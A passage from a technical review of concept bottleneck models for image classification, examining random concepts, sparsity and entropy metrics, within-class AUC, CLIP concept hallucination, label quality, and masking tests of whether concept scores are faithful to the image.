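A random concept is a random weighted sum of all the features. One such sum carries little information about an image, but two images with different features are unlikely to have similar values for many of them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states that a random projection of a finite set of points into enough dimensions will, with high probability, approximately preserve the distance between every pair. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Images therefore stay about as close together or far apart in the space of random concepts as they were in feature space, so classes that were well separated remain so.

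Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the lemma for smooth surfaces. The number of features, *d*, may be in the thousands, but there is evidence that real images occupy a region with far fewer dimensions, *m*, because the features vary together. The number of random concepts needed then grows in proportion to *m* but only with the logarithm of *d*, so a model may need far fewer than *d* concepts to retain nearly all the information in the features.

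They also show how a classifier could recover the features exactly if the region is flat, meaning that it is a linear subspace. Every feature vector can then be written as *a* = *Uz*, where *U* is a fixed matrix with *m* columns and *z* contains *m* numbers that describe the image. The reconstruction goes as follows:

1. A random matrix *P* with *K* rows produces the concept scores *c* = *Pa* = *PUz*.
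2. If *K* is at least *m*, the columns of *PU* are independent with probability 1, so it has a left inverse (*PU*)⁺, and *z* = (*PU*)⁺*c*.
3. Multiplying by *U* recovers the features, *a* = *U*(*PU*)⁺*c*.
4. The original classifier, with weights *W*_g, can now make its usual prediction from *W*_g *a*.

All four steps are linear, so the final layer of a concept bottleneck model can perform steps 2 to 4 with the single matrix *W*_g *U*(*PU*)⁺. If *m* were 50, 50 random concepts would be enough, even with 2,048 features. Passing the scores through an invertible function such as tanh also preserves the information, although the classifier has to undo that function first.

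Real features are unlikely to lie exactly in a flat subspace, so this is an idealised case. To see how far it holds in practice, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained classifiers for CIFAR-100 with a version of CLIP as the backbone. They drew the concept vectors at random, froze them, and trained only the final linear layer. As they added concepts, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. The error of a linear decoder trained to reconstruct the features from the scores also fell steadily, which supports their explanation.

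They then compared these models with bottleneck models of the same size that used meaningful concepts from Broden (a labelled image dataset), ConceptNet (a database of general knowledge) and GPT-3.5. These included Post-hoc and Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models. On both CIFAR-10 and birds, the models with meaningful concepts were about as accurate as those with random concepts, or only marginally better. This is stronger evidence than the Roman law experiment in one respect, because it covers several kinds of model and a range of sizes. It doesn't show that the meaningful concepts had bad scores, since accurate scores could have produced the same curve.

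### Comparing models at a fixed number of concepts

If random concepts do well because there are many of them, one response is to limit how many a prediction may use. Srivastava and colleagues propose the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer:

NEC = (1 / *C*) Σ (number of concepts with a nonzero weight for class *i*), summed over the *C* classes.

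The VLG-CBM paper recommends comparing models at an NEC of 5, few enough concepts for a person to inspect. The next table shows accuracy at this value for random concepts and three methods, including VLG-CBM, which learns its concepts from an object detector's labels.

| Dataset | Backbone | Random concepts | Label-Free | *Language in a Bottle* | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 78.69% | 88.55% |
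| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 44.82% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 24.27% | 59.74% |
| Birds | CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 41.97% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | – | 73.15% |
| Birds | ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | – | 75.79% |

In most rows, random concepts now do much worse than the others, so the limit works as intended. But in the last row, which uses a ResNet-18 backbone, random concepts classified 68.91% of birds correctly and beat the Label-Free model by 15 points. This is probably because the network had already been trained on the same bird species, so even a random mixture of its features contains a lot of information about the species. The limit also applies to each class separately, so training could choose a different handful of the 512 concepts in this test's random layer for each species.

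A low NEC can also make an explanation more faithful to the decision, because explanations often list only the concepts with the largest contributions. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the Label-Free model's predictions changed, as did 81% of those from *Language in a Bottle*. Five concepts were therefore not enough to account for many of these decisions. Only 0.12% of predictions changed for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5.

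However, accuracy at a fixed NEC has a serious gap as a test of whether concepts are visible. Suppose a layer has one score per species, each labelled with a body part but responding to everything about that species. It would classify perfectly with an NEC of 1, although leakage would be as bad as it could be. Keeping NEC low reduces the accuracy of layers that spread information thinly over many scores, such as a random layer, but not of layers where each score responds to a whole class. Such scores could partly explain VLG-CBM's high accuracy, because its detector looks in each training image only for concepts on the list for that image's class.

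### A non-linear layer and an entropy score

Tapli and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, they put a ReLU between two linear layers in the part of the model that computes the concept scores, and train that part to reproduce the scores of an image-text model called SAIL. ReLU is a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the two layers are no longer equivalent to a single matrix.

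The choice of concepts had a large effect on the non-linear model. On ImageNet100, replacing GPT-3's concepts with random strings lowered its accuracy by roughly 25 points, but made almost no difference to the linear model. The non-linear layer also lowered accuracy with sensible concepts, from 87.96% to 82.27%. Training the final layer to imitate a classifier without a bottleneck raised it back to about 85%.

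A non-linear layer makes accuracy more informative about a concept set as a whole. But accuracy is still roughly 60% after dropping 25 points from about 85%, in a task where guessing would give 1%. SAIL assigns a similarity to any string, and 2,500 of these similarities evidently contain a lot of information about an image even when the strings are meaningless. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that their final models still need to be checked for leakage.

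The second remedy is a score for judging a concept set before training. For each image, they compute the image-text model's similarity to every concept, rescale the similarities by their mean and standard deviation over the training data, and keep the 100 highest. The softmax function turns these into probabilities *p*, and the score is their entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ,

averaged over all images. Entropy is low when a few concepts have most of the probability and high when it is spread evenly. With 100 concepts, the maximum is about 4.61. Using SAIL on ImageNet100, they obtained 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. A value of 3.66 corresponds to an even spread over about 39 concepts, and 4.57 to an even spread over about 96. A second version of the score averages the similarities within each class first.

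This separation depends heavily on the image-text model. Tapli and colleagues also report the score for CLIP, FLAIR and SigLIP. The next table shows the first version's results for GPT-3's concepts (or, for birds, human-written attributes) and for Roman law. Lower scores are supposed to be better.

| Model | ImageNet100: relevant | ImageNet100: Roman law | Birds: relevant | Birds: Roman law | Places365: relevant | Places365: Roman law |
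|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.305 | 4.491 | 3.077 | 4.505 |
| CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.482 | 4.472 |
| FLAIR | 4.545 | 4.511 | 4.459 | 4.533 | 4.534 | 4.531 |
| SigLIP | 4.494 | 4.534 | 4.463 | 4.534 | 4.512 | 4.539 |

Roman law terms score higher than the relevant concepts in four of the twelve comparisons. With CLIP, terms like "mancipatio" score higher for photographs of birds than the attributes that people wrote for them. Tapli and colleagues describe the separation between relevant and unrelated concepts as clear and consistent across models, but their numbers support this only for SAIL and, more weakly, for SigLIP.

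They also tested whether the score can help remove meaningless concepts from a set. They mixed bird attributes with random strings, which made up a quarter of the set, and removed the concepts whose absence lowered entropy the most. They report that random strings made up 17.9% of the removed concepts, against 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. The 13.7% is puzzling, since random removal should take about 25% strings. It may instead be the share of all the random strings that were removed. Either way, the improvement is modest.

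The non-linear layer cannot show that a concept is visible in an image, because it learns to copy SAIL's scores and can at best match them. If SAIL gives "yellow belly" a high score for a bird photographed from behind, a perfectly trained layer will too. Classification accuracy would not reveal this error, because the score can still help the classifier identify the species.

The entropy score also depends on the image-text model, since it is computed only from that model's similarities. Suppose three concepts have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for a photograph. The entropy is 0.64 whichever concept has the 0.8, so the concept set scores as well for a confident mistake as for a confident correct answer. A strong semantic association can even improve the score by concentrating probability on a few concepts that usually go with the species. If someone swapped the names "yellow belly" and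 "black wings" throughout a finished model, its entropy and accuracy would stay the same, although many of its explanations would become false.

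## How do concept scores compare with what people see in the image?

The most direct way to check a concept name in an explanation, such as "yellow belly", is to ask people which photographs show a yellow belly and compare their answers with the model's scores for that concept. The result depends heavily on which photographs are included.

Researchers often measure this agreement with the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To compute it, pair every image that shows the concept with every image that does not. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the image that shows the concept has the higher score, with ties counted as half:

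AUC = (1 / *n*₊*n*₋) Σ *h*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ), summed over the *n*₊ images *i* that show the concept and the *n*₋ images *j* that do not,

where *h* is 1 if *s*ᵢ > *s*ⱼ, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. No threshold is needed.

### The within-class test

Suppose a dataset has 100 images of class A and 100 of class B, and a certain part is visible in 80 of the class A images and none of the class B images. A model scores the part 1 in every class A image and 0 in every class B image, so the score depends only on the class.

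There are 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs of one image with the part and one without. In 8,000 of them, the image without the part belongs to class B, and the score ranks the pair correctly. In the other 1,600, both images belong to class A and their scores tie. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the pooled AUC is (8,000 + 800) / 9,600, or about 0.92. Accuracy also looks good, since a threshold of 0.5 classifies 180 of the 200 images correctly.

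A within-class test uses only the 100 images of class A. All 1,600 pairs are ties, so the AUC is 0.5. This is the correct result, because the score does not indicate whether a particular image of class A shows the part.

The pooled figure is high because five sixths of the pairs contain images of different classes. This share is usually higher in larger datasets. With 200 equally common species, each showing the part in half of its photographs, only one pair in 200 would contain two photographs of the same species. A model could be wrong about all of those pairs with almost no effect on its pooled figure.

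Pooling species can also make a score look worse than it is. In the toy model of the yellow belly, with four equally common kinds of photograph, the AUC is 1 within each species but only 0.75 when the species are pooled, because a hidden belly in species A scores higher (0.24) than a visible one in species B (0.20).

### A probe for concept hallucination

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this kind of test to CLIP. They chose sets of two classes and one concept, where the concept is strongly linked to the first class and absent from the second. For example, one set consists of tiger cats, gondolas and the concept "tail". They then compared CLIP's scores for the concept in three groups of images:

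- images of the first class that show the concept,
- images of the first class that do not,
- images of the second class, which never show it.

They used nine or ten such sets from each of three datasets and repeated the random sampling of images ten times. The ImageNet concepts are object parts, with outlines from PartImageNet++. MonumAI contains 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles, with concepts such as "pointed arch". CUB, which most of this research uses, covers 200 bird species. The next table shows the mean scores and two differences calculated from them. The gap between classes is calculated only from images without the concept.

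| Dataset | First class, shown | First class, not shown | Second class | Gap within class | Gap between classes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.07 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | −0.03 | 2.88 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.17 | 4.36 | 0.40 |

On MonumAI and ImageNet, the gap in concept scores between classes is 20 to 26 times the gap within a class. On CUB, images without the concept scored slightly higher than images with it. Large gaps between classes are expected, since classes such as goldfish and analogue clock look very different. Faithfulness to the image depends on how much the score changes when the part disappears but the class stays the same, and that change is small.

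The failure rate is the share of cases in which the group of images without the concept got a higher score than the group with it, so random scores would give a rate of about 0.5. Kazmierczak and colleagues call rates of 0.40 to 0.50 high. Because the rate compares groups of images, 0.40 does not mean that CLIP hallucinated the part in 40% of photographs. The number of independent cases is also small. If there are about ten per dataset, random scores would produce four or fewer failures 38% of the time, so the rates of 0.40 are not clear evidence that CLIP detects the part at all.

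Comparing groups is also easier than comparing single images, because averaging removes much of the variation between photographs, but a reader of an explanation has only one image. If the scores followed normal distributions with the ImageNet means and the spreads reported with them (1.93 and 1.37), an image that shows the part would outscore one that does not about 53% of the time. The average of 100 images that show the part would outscore the average of 100 that do not about 76% of the time.

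The within-class AUC is therefore the more useful result. Before the paper's proposed repair, the raw CLIP score had a within-class AUC of 0.550 on MonumAI, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.485 on CUB. On ImageNet and CUB, the score was no better than guessing at separating images of a class that show the part from those that don't.

The test may somewhat understate how much CLIP's scores depend on whether a part is visible. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that images without the part include many more close-ups, which raises their scores. A photograph that cuts off a cat's tail, for example, usually shows the rest of the cat at a larger size. If the framing raises the score about as much as the missing tail lowers it, the two effects cancel and CLIP appears not to respond to the tail. Comparing images with similar framing would separate the two effects.

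Another problem with the bird results is that CUB has no outlines for these concepts, so the researchers used the detector Grounding DINO to decide which photographs show them. One concept is "brown or grayish body" for the whip-poor-will, a bird that is brown and grey all over. Nearly all photographs of the bird show its body, so many of the images in the "not shown" group are probably ones where the detector missed it. The AUC of 0.485 therefore measures disagreement between two models, so the ImageNet result is better evidence.

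### CLIP and expert-defined concepts

In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on concepts defined by experts rather than concept lists from language models, which contain odd phrases that could explain poor scores. They compared CLIP's scores with the labels in three datasets and also trained a linear classifier on the scores.

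| Dataset | Number of concepts | Class accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 312 | 75.84% | 24.43% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 85 | 90.14% | 49.02% |
| RIVAL (everyday objects and animals) | 18 | 95.63% | 58.85% |

Concept accuracy was much lower than class accuracy on all three, but the percentages in the two columns are not on the same scale. Most of the 312 bird attributes are alternatives, such as the possible colours of a wing, so any one bird lacks most of them. If concept accuracy were the share of attributes labelled correctly, a model that always answered "absent" would score far above 24%. The figure probably measures something stricter, such as how many of the highest-ranked concepts are correct.

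In one example from Selvaraj and colleagues, seven of CLIP's eight highest-scoring concepts for a bird were orange parts, including the bill, throat, upper tail and wing. The eighth was "a black coloured throat", which contradicts the orange throat. They conclude that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts. CLIP can make this error without recognising the species. A bird with a yellow back could get a high score for "yellow belly" simply because the picture contains a lot of yellow.

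Selvaraj and colleagues use expert concepts from AwA2, some of which cannot be seen in an image, such as "smelly", "hunter" and "fast". This contradicts their argument that expert concepts are preferable partly because experts ensure that every concept can be seen. After they trained a model to match the labels more closely, "smelly" was among its top concepts for a photograph of a chimpanzee. This may count as an improvement by the paper's measure, since chimpanzees may well have that label, but it makes the explanation no more faithful to the image.

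### Models trained on another model's labels

Many concept bottleneck models start from CLIP's raw scores, and further training might correct some of their errors. Debole and colleagues tested this (first released in 2025, journal version 2026). They compared *Language in a Bottle*, the Label-Free model and VLG-CBM, which gets its labels from Grounding DINO, with two baselines. One baseline was trained on human concept labels and the other on LLaVA's yes/no answers.

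All five models used the same concept set, taken from the human annotations, so that differences between concept lists could not affect the comparison. The comparison covered three datasets. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes and has 42 concepts for the colours, sizes and shapes of objects. The task is to say whether a scene contains a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the models predict the recorded gender from 39 concepts such as "wearing necktie". CUB has 112 concepts.

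The next table shows the F1 score for the class and the average AUC for the concepts. F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Shapes3D: class | Shapes3D: concepts | CelebA: class | CelebA: concepts | CUB: class | CUB: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
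| *Language in a Bottle* | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Label-Free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The Label-Free model recognised the red pill almost as well as the model trained on human labels and did slightly better than it on CelebA, but its concept scores were much worse in both cases. Only VLG-CBM on birds had concept scores near those of the model trained on human labels.

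Many of the concept values are oddly low. Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing gives 0.5. An average AUC of 0.25 over 112 concepts is unlikely, because it would mean that the scores were systematically backwards and that reversing their sign would raise the AUC to 0.75. The values would make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, where random guessing gives the share of images that have the concept. The order of the models is probably more reliable than the values.

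In Shapes3D, the class reveals very little about most concepts. Scenes without a red pill can have a floor of any colour, so a model can't get a good concept score by recognising the class, whereas it can with birds. The models trained on other models' labels did badly on Shapes3D. This fits the idea that pooled scores on birds benefit from knowledge of the species, but it could also be because computer-generated scenes are unlike the images on which CLIP and the others were trained, as Debole and colleagues suggest. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

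Debole and colleagues also measured what else the scores contain. For leakage, they extended the comparison between a classifier trained on predicted concepts and one trained on true labels. They sorted the *k* concepts by how strongly the true labels correlate with the class, weakest first, and trained both classifiers on the first concept, then the first two, and so on. If gap(*ℓ*) is the first classifier's lead in F1 when both use *ℓ* concepts, the measure is

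LEAK = (1 / *kZ*) Σ max(gap(*ℓ*), 0), summed over *ℓ* from 1 to *k*,

where *Z* is one minus the average F1 of the classifier that uses true labels. The maximum is 1. Starting with the weakest concepts makes leakage easier to notice, because they should be almost useless for predicting the class.

On CelebA, leakage was 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 for the LLaVA baseline, and even the model trained on human labels had leakage of 0.41. On birds, it was at most 0.02 for all the models without human labels. Debole and colleagues warn that a model with poor class predictions will show little leakage by this measure. Leakage may also be low because the bird labels already identify the species almost perfectly, so predicted scores can add little information.

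A further measure, disentanglement, tests whether each score is informative about one concept or about many. A random forest, a classifier made up of many decision trees, predicts the true concepts from the scores. If *P*ᵢⱼ is the share of score *i*'s total importance that goes to predicting true concept *j*, the measure for that score is

*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σ *P*ᵢⱼ log_k *P*ᵢⱼ, summed over the *k* true concepts *j*.

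Disentanglement is 1 if a concept score helps to predict only one concept, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. On birds, the average was 0.75 with human labels and 0.60 for VLG-CBM, but only 0.19 for the Label-Free model. Across all 75 trained models, disentanglement rose with concept AUC (rank correlation 0.86), so models with poor concept scores tended to mix several concepts in each score. A score with high disentanglement can still have the wrong name. For example, a score labelled "yellow belly" could be informative only about black wings.

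### How good are the labels themselves?

Every result so far was measured against a set of labels assumed to be correct. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. It marks six as having noisy concept labels, five as having missing ones and eight as including subjective concepts. CUB, which 72 of the papers used, has all three problems.

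When labels are assigned per class, as in Koh and colleagues' majority vote, a within-class test is impossible because every photograph of a species has the same attributes. The pooled test becomes even more misleading. In the example with classes A and B, 80% of the images of class A show the part, so a majority vote would mark it as present in all 100. The score that depends only on the class would then have an AUC of 1. A score that was 1 when the part was visible and 0 otherwise would get 0.90, because its 20 correct zeros in class A would count as mistakes.

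This probably affects the bird results in Debole and colleagues' study. They use 112 attributes, the same number that Koh and colleagues kept after their vote, which suggests that the labels describe species. Grounding DINO's labels agreed with them with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. LLaVA's had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.66, but Debole and colleagues' prompt to LLaVA named the class, so a model that knows what the species looks like could answer correctly without using the photograph. On CelebA, where the class determines far fewer of the concepts, LLaVA's precision was 0.69 and Grounding DINO's was 0.56.

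**Disagreement between annotators.** The CelebA concepts include "attractive", "big nose" and "young", and two careful people could easily disagree about them. Even concepts like "grey wing" and "buff wing" leave some room for judgement. Errors of this kind pull a measured AUC towards 0.5. If *a* is the share of images marked "present" that really show the concept, and *b* is the share of images marked "absent" that also do, then

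measured AUC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)(true AUC − 0.5),

as long as the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's scores.

For class A, suppose annotators mislabel 10% of the images that show the part and 10% of those that don't. They mark 74 images as "present", of which 72 show the part, and 26 as "absent", of which 8 show it. So *a* is 0.97 and *b* is 0.31, and a score that was right about every image would have a measured AUC of only 0.83. A low within-class AUC can therefore reflect bad labels as well as bad scores. Having several people label a sample of the same images helps, because their agreement indicates how high an AUC a score could realistically reach.

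Skirzyński and colleagues count the "not visible" entries in the bird dataset as missing labels. That makes sense for someone who wants to know the colour of the bird's belly. But the entries are useful for judging faithfulness to the image, because they identify the photographs in which a high score for "yellow belly" would be a concept hallucination. Dropping these photographs removes the most informative cases from the test. Marking the concept as "absent" in them is better, but it mixes birds whose bellies are out of view with birds whose bellies are visibly white. A model might score "yellow belly" low for the white bellies and high for the hidden ones, so it would be best to report the two groups separately.

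### Synthetic benchmarks

Computer-generated images avoid these problems because the program that draws a picture also records what is in it. Skirzyński and colleagues built such a benchmark from 7,680 cartoon robots of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. The robots differ in nine features, such as head shape and whether they have antennae. The researchers chose the rule that assigns a type based on these features, so they know both the true concepts and how much each should matter. In their main version, no single feature decides the type, so robots of the same type can differ in any feature.

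The Label-Free model, trained with concept labels from CLIP, classified 71.9% of robots correctly. Replacing its uncertain concept scores with the true values lowered its accuracy to 53.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. A model trained on true labels for the features in the rule improved from 84.5% to 92.0% after the same correction.

Skirzyński and colleagues also rounded CLIP's scores to yes or no, and accuracy dropped by a similar amount. Rounding doesn't correct CLIP's mistakes, so much of the drop must come from losing the extra information in the decimals, which is known as leakage. This control would be worth adding to any experiment that replaces scores with true attributes, including Yun and colleagues' test on birds.

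The benchmark also shows that average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. The researchers compared corrections from a simulated expert, who was right 80% of the time on every concept, with corrections from a language model, which was right about 80% of the time overall. The expert's corrections gave the concept bottleneck model 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's gave it only 11%. The language model was wrong mostly about whether a robot has knees, a tiny detail in images of 32 by 32 pixels and the concept that most often needed correcting. Reporting agreement for each concept separately would have revealed this weakness.

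Small errors add up when an explanation lists many concepts, as a second benchmark shows. In it, models check Sudoku boards, each with 27 concepts, one for every row, column and block that must contain the digits 1 to 9. A model that is right about each concept 99% of the time, with independent errors, will still get at least one wrong on 24% of boards. In the experiment, blurrier images lowered accuracy on each concept by only a few percentage points, but the share of boards with at least one error rose from a quarter to more than half.

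Synthetic benchmarks are less suited to measuring semantic association. CLIP may have learned from web captions that a certain bird has a yellow belly, but it cannot have learned that Glorps usually have antennae, because nobody has written web captions about them. The robots also always face the viewer with their whole body in the frame, so a feature can be too small to make out but is never turned away or cut off. Real photographs are most likely to produce concept hallucinations when a feature is hidden in one of those two ways. Rendering familiar animals in different poses would be a useful extension, because the program could record which parts are visible and CLIP would still recognise the species.

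## Does the concept leave the explanation when its evidence is removed?

A within-class test compares different photographs, which also differ in framing, pose and light. A test on a single photograph avoids these differences and can check whether a concept's score depends on the pixels that show the concept. The table lists four such tests for a bird whose explanation includes "yellow belly", ordered by how strongly a failure counts against the explanation.

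| Test | Procedure | Quantity to report | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Map the pixels that most affect the score and compare the map with the belly's location | Share of images in which the peak of the map is on the belly | The peak is elsewhere |
| Removal | Mask the belly, then separately mask an equal area elsewhere | How much further the score falls for the belly, and how often the concept stays in the explanation | Both masks have a similar effect |
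| Alteration | Repaint the belly white and leave the rest alone | Share of correct answers, and share that still give the old answer | The explanation still lists "yellow belly" |
| Withheld image | Ask for the explanation without supplying an image | Share of answers that describe a belly anyway | The description appears without an image |

### Comparing a heat map with the part's location

A heat map estimates how much each region of an image contributes to a score. The simplest kind uses gradients, which indicate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) applied three gradient-based methods to bottleneck models trained on human labels for birds. The maps they show for "wing pattern" cover the whole bird, and none of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg color". They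 give individual examples without an overall measure, and they suspect that existing heat-map methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks.

In their other experiment, which doesn't depend on heat maps, they trained models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from one concept at a time. As in Debole and colleagues' leakage test, they compared the results with predictions from the true concept values. When they trained the concept and the grade together, the root mean square error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. Predictions from the true values had higher errors, between 0.59 and 0.80, so the concept scores had leaked information about the grade.

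Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the heat-map test into a number. They crop each photograph to the bird, find the peak of the concept's heat map and draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around it. Their trustworthiness score is

*S* = (1 / *C*) Σ *q*ᵢ, summed over the *C* concepts,

where *q*ᵢ is the share of images with concept *i* in which the box contains the annotated location of the right body part. The next table shows the score for four of their eight backbones. The last two are transformers and the others are convolutional networks.

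| Model | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | DeiT-S | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM (human labels) | 22.6% | 24.6% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| Label-Free | 29.5% | 31.6% | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Post-hoc | 34.1% | 46.4% | 10.7% | 12.7% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 62.8% | 70.2% | 46.3% | 42.4% |

If the images had the usual width of 224 pixels, the box would cover 16% of the area, so a randomly placed box would contain a given point at most 16% of the time. The three older models did no better than this guessing rate with the transformers. Classification accuracy did not reveal this problem, since the original CBM was most accurate (81.5%) with Swin-S, where its trustworthiness score was lowest.

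The maps may explain some of this. Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++ for the older models, but that method was designed for convolutional networks and may work less well for transformers. Their own model locates concepts by comparing each region of the image with learned vectors called "part-prototypes", so its maps come from a different method and the comparison between models is not entirely fair. Even when a map is accurate, a peak over the belly does not guarantee that the score depends only on the belly, because a network combines information from distant pixels as it processes an image. The test also needs images in which the part has a location, so it cannot show what happens when the belly is out of view.

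### Removing the part

Masking the belly tests the score more directly, but any mask can disturb a model, so the test needs a control. The quantity of interest is

removal effect = *s*(control masked) − *s*(part masked),

where *s* is the concept score and the control mask covers an equal area away from the part. The same procedure works for any concept that occupies part of an image, whether a beak in a photograph or a runway in a satellite image.

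In the toy model of the yellow belly, species A had a class term of 0.24 and an evidence term of 0.03, for a score of 0.27. Suppose that any mask also lowers the score by 0.01. Masking the belly then gives 0.23 and masking a patch elsewhere gives 0.26. The difference of 0.03 is the removal effect, and it equals the evidence term. But 0.23 is still above the earlier threshold of 0.22, so the concept counts as present even with the belly masked. Because removing the evidence can lower the score without changing the explanation, both results are worth reporting.

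In an example from Huang and colleagues, a bottleneck model trained on human labels gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4% for one bird, and still gave it 82.7% after they removed the bird's head from the image. They don't report a control mask for this example, but one would hardly change the conclusion, because the concept stays firmly in the explanation after a fall of only 3.7 points.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran the test with controls in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* For each concept, they masked the part of the image that belongs to it and, separately, the parts that belong to other concepts. They used the standard bird dataset, everyday scenes from COCO with objects such as bowls and spoons as the concepts, and synthetic pictures in which each position holds a square or a triangle. The table shows the average change in a concept's score,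 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the models, CEM and ProbCBM, represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number.

| Images | Model | Own part masked | Other parts masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Basic CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds | Basic CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-Free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
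| Birds | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Basic CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The basic model passes the test on the synthetic shapes. If squares and triangles are equally common, 0.5 is the average change to expect from a model that was always right and has lost all information about the masked shape. After masking, such a model gives "square" a constant score *p*, so its score changes by 1 − *p* for the half of images with a square and by *p* for the other half, which averages 0.5 for any *p*.

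Every model failed on the bird images. Masking the tail affected the score for tail colour about as much as masking another part did. Raman and colleagues explain that the models infer the tail's colour from the body or head. This dataset's labels are usually assigned by species, which encourages such inference. The basic model did somewhat better on COCO, whose labels record which objects are in each picture.

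In Raman and colleagues' masking tests on shapes, CEM and ProbCBM classified every picture correctly, yet masking an irrelevant shape changed their scores nearly as much as masking the relevant one. This is evidence against the paper's suggestion that such models could be a remedy. The averages use absolute changes, so a rise counts the same as a fall. A removal test should report the direction of the change, because masking a concept that was present should lower its score.

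High concept accuracy cannot rule out this kind of inference. Raman and colleagues prove that a concept can be predicted from *s* other concepts alone with an error of at most *α* + (1 − *β*)ˢ, if each of them has some value that occurs with probability at least *β* and predicts the concept correctly with probability at least 1 − *α*. For example, if *α* is 0.05, *β* is 0.5 and *s* is 5, the error is at most about 8%. The second term is the chance that none of the five concepts has its informative value, assuming they vary independently. Bird attributes are strongly correlated, so a model could plausibly predict tail colour accurately without using the tail.

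### Objections to masking, and the controls that answer them

**The masked image looks unnatural.** A bird with a black patch over it is unlike the training images, so its score may change for reasons unrelated to the missing part. The control mask cancels the effect of having a patch somewhere, but not the effect of the patch's colour, since black could itself count as evidence for "black belly". Raman and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with the mean colour and report that the results held. Painting plausible background or plumage over the part makes the image look more natural, but the painting tool may put back some of the evidence, so someone has to check the edited images.

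The shape of a mask can also reveal the part it hides. A mask that follows the outline of a long, hooked beak still shows the beak's shape. A rectangular or circular mask hides the outline better but removes more of the surroundings.

**Removing the part also removes context.** A yellow belly helps identify the species, so masking it may lower the score for "yellow belly" only because the model becomes less confident in the species. A score based entirely on the species could then fall as much as a faithful one. Masking a patch of sky would not detect this, because sky does little to identify the species. A better control is to mask another body part that is equally useful for identifying the bird, as measured by how far each mask lowers the species score. It also helps to track other concepts, because if masking the belly lowers "black wings" as much as "yellow belly", the model has probably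 just become less confident in the species.

A removal test covers only the changes that were tried. Raman and colleagues also searched for the worst possible changes to the pixels outside a concept's region. In the synthetic pictures, these changes could shift concept scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. The basic model in the table was one of these networks, so a score can pass the test with ordinary masks and still be vulnerable to other changes. Natural photographs are unlikely to contain such changes, so this vulnerability matters more for security than for everyday explanations.

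### Changing the part

Repainting a yellow belly white keeps the image complete but changes the correct answer. A faithful model should lower its score for "yellow belly" and raise it for "white belly". If it still outputs "yellow belly", it contradicts what is visible, which is stronger evidence of a fault than outputting "yellow belly" after the belly has been removed.

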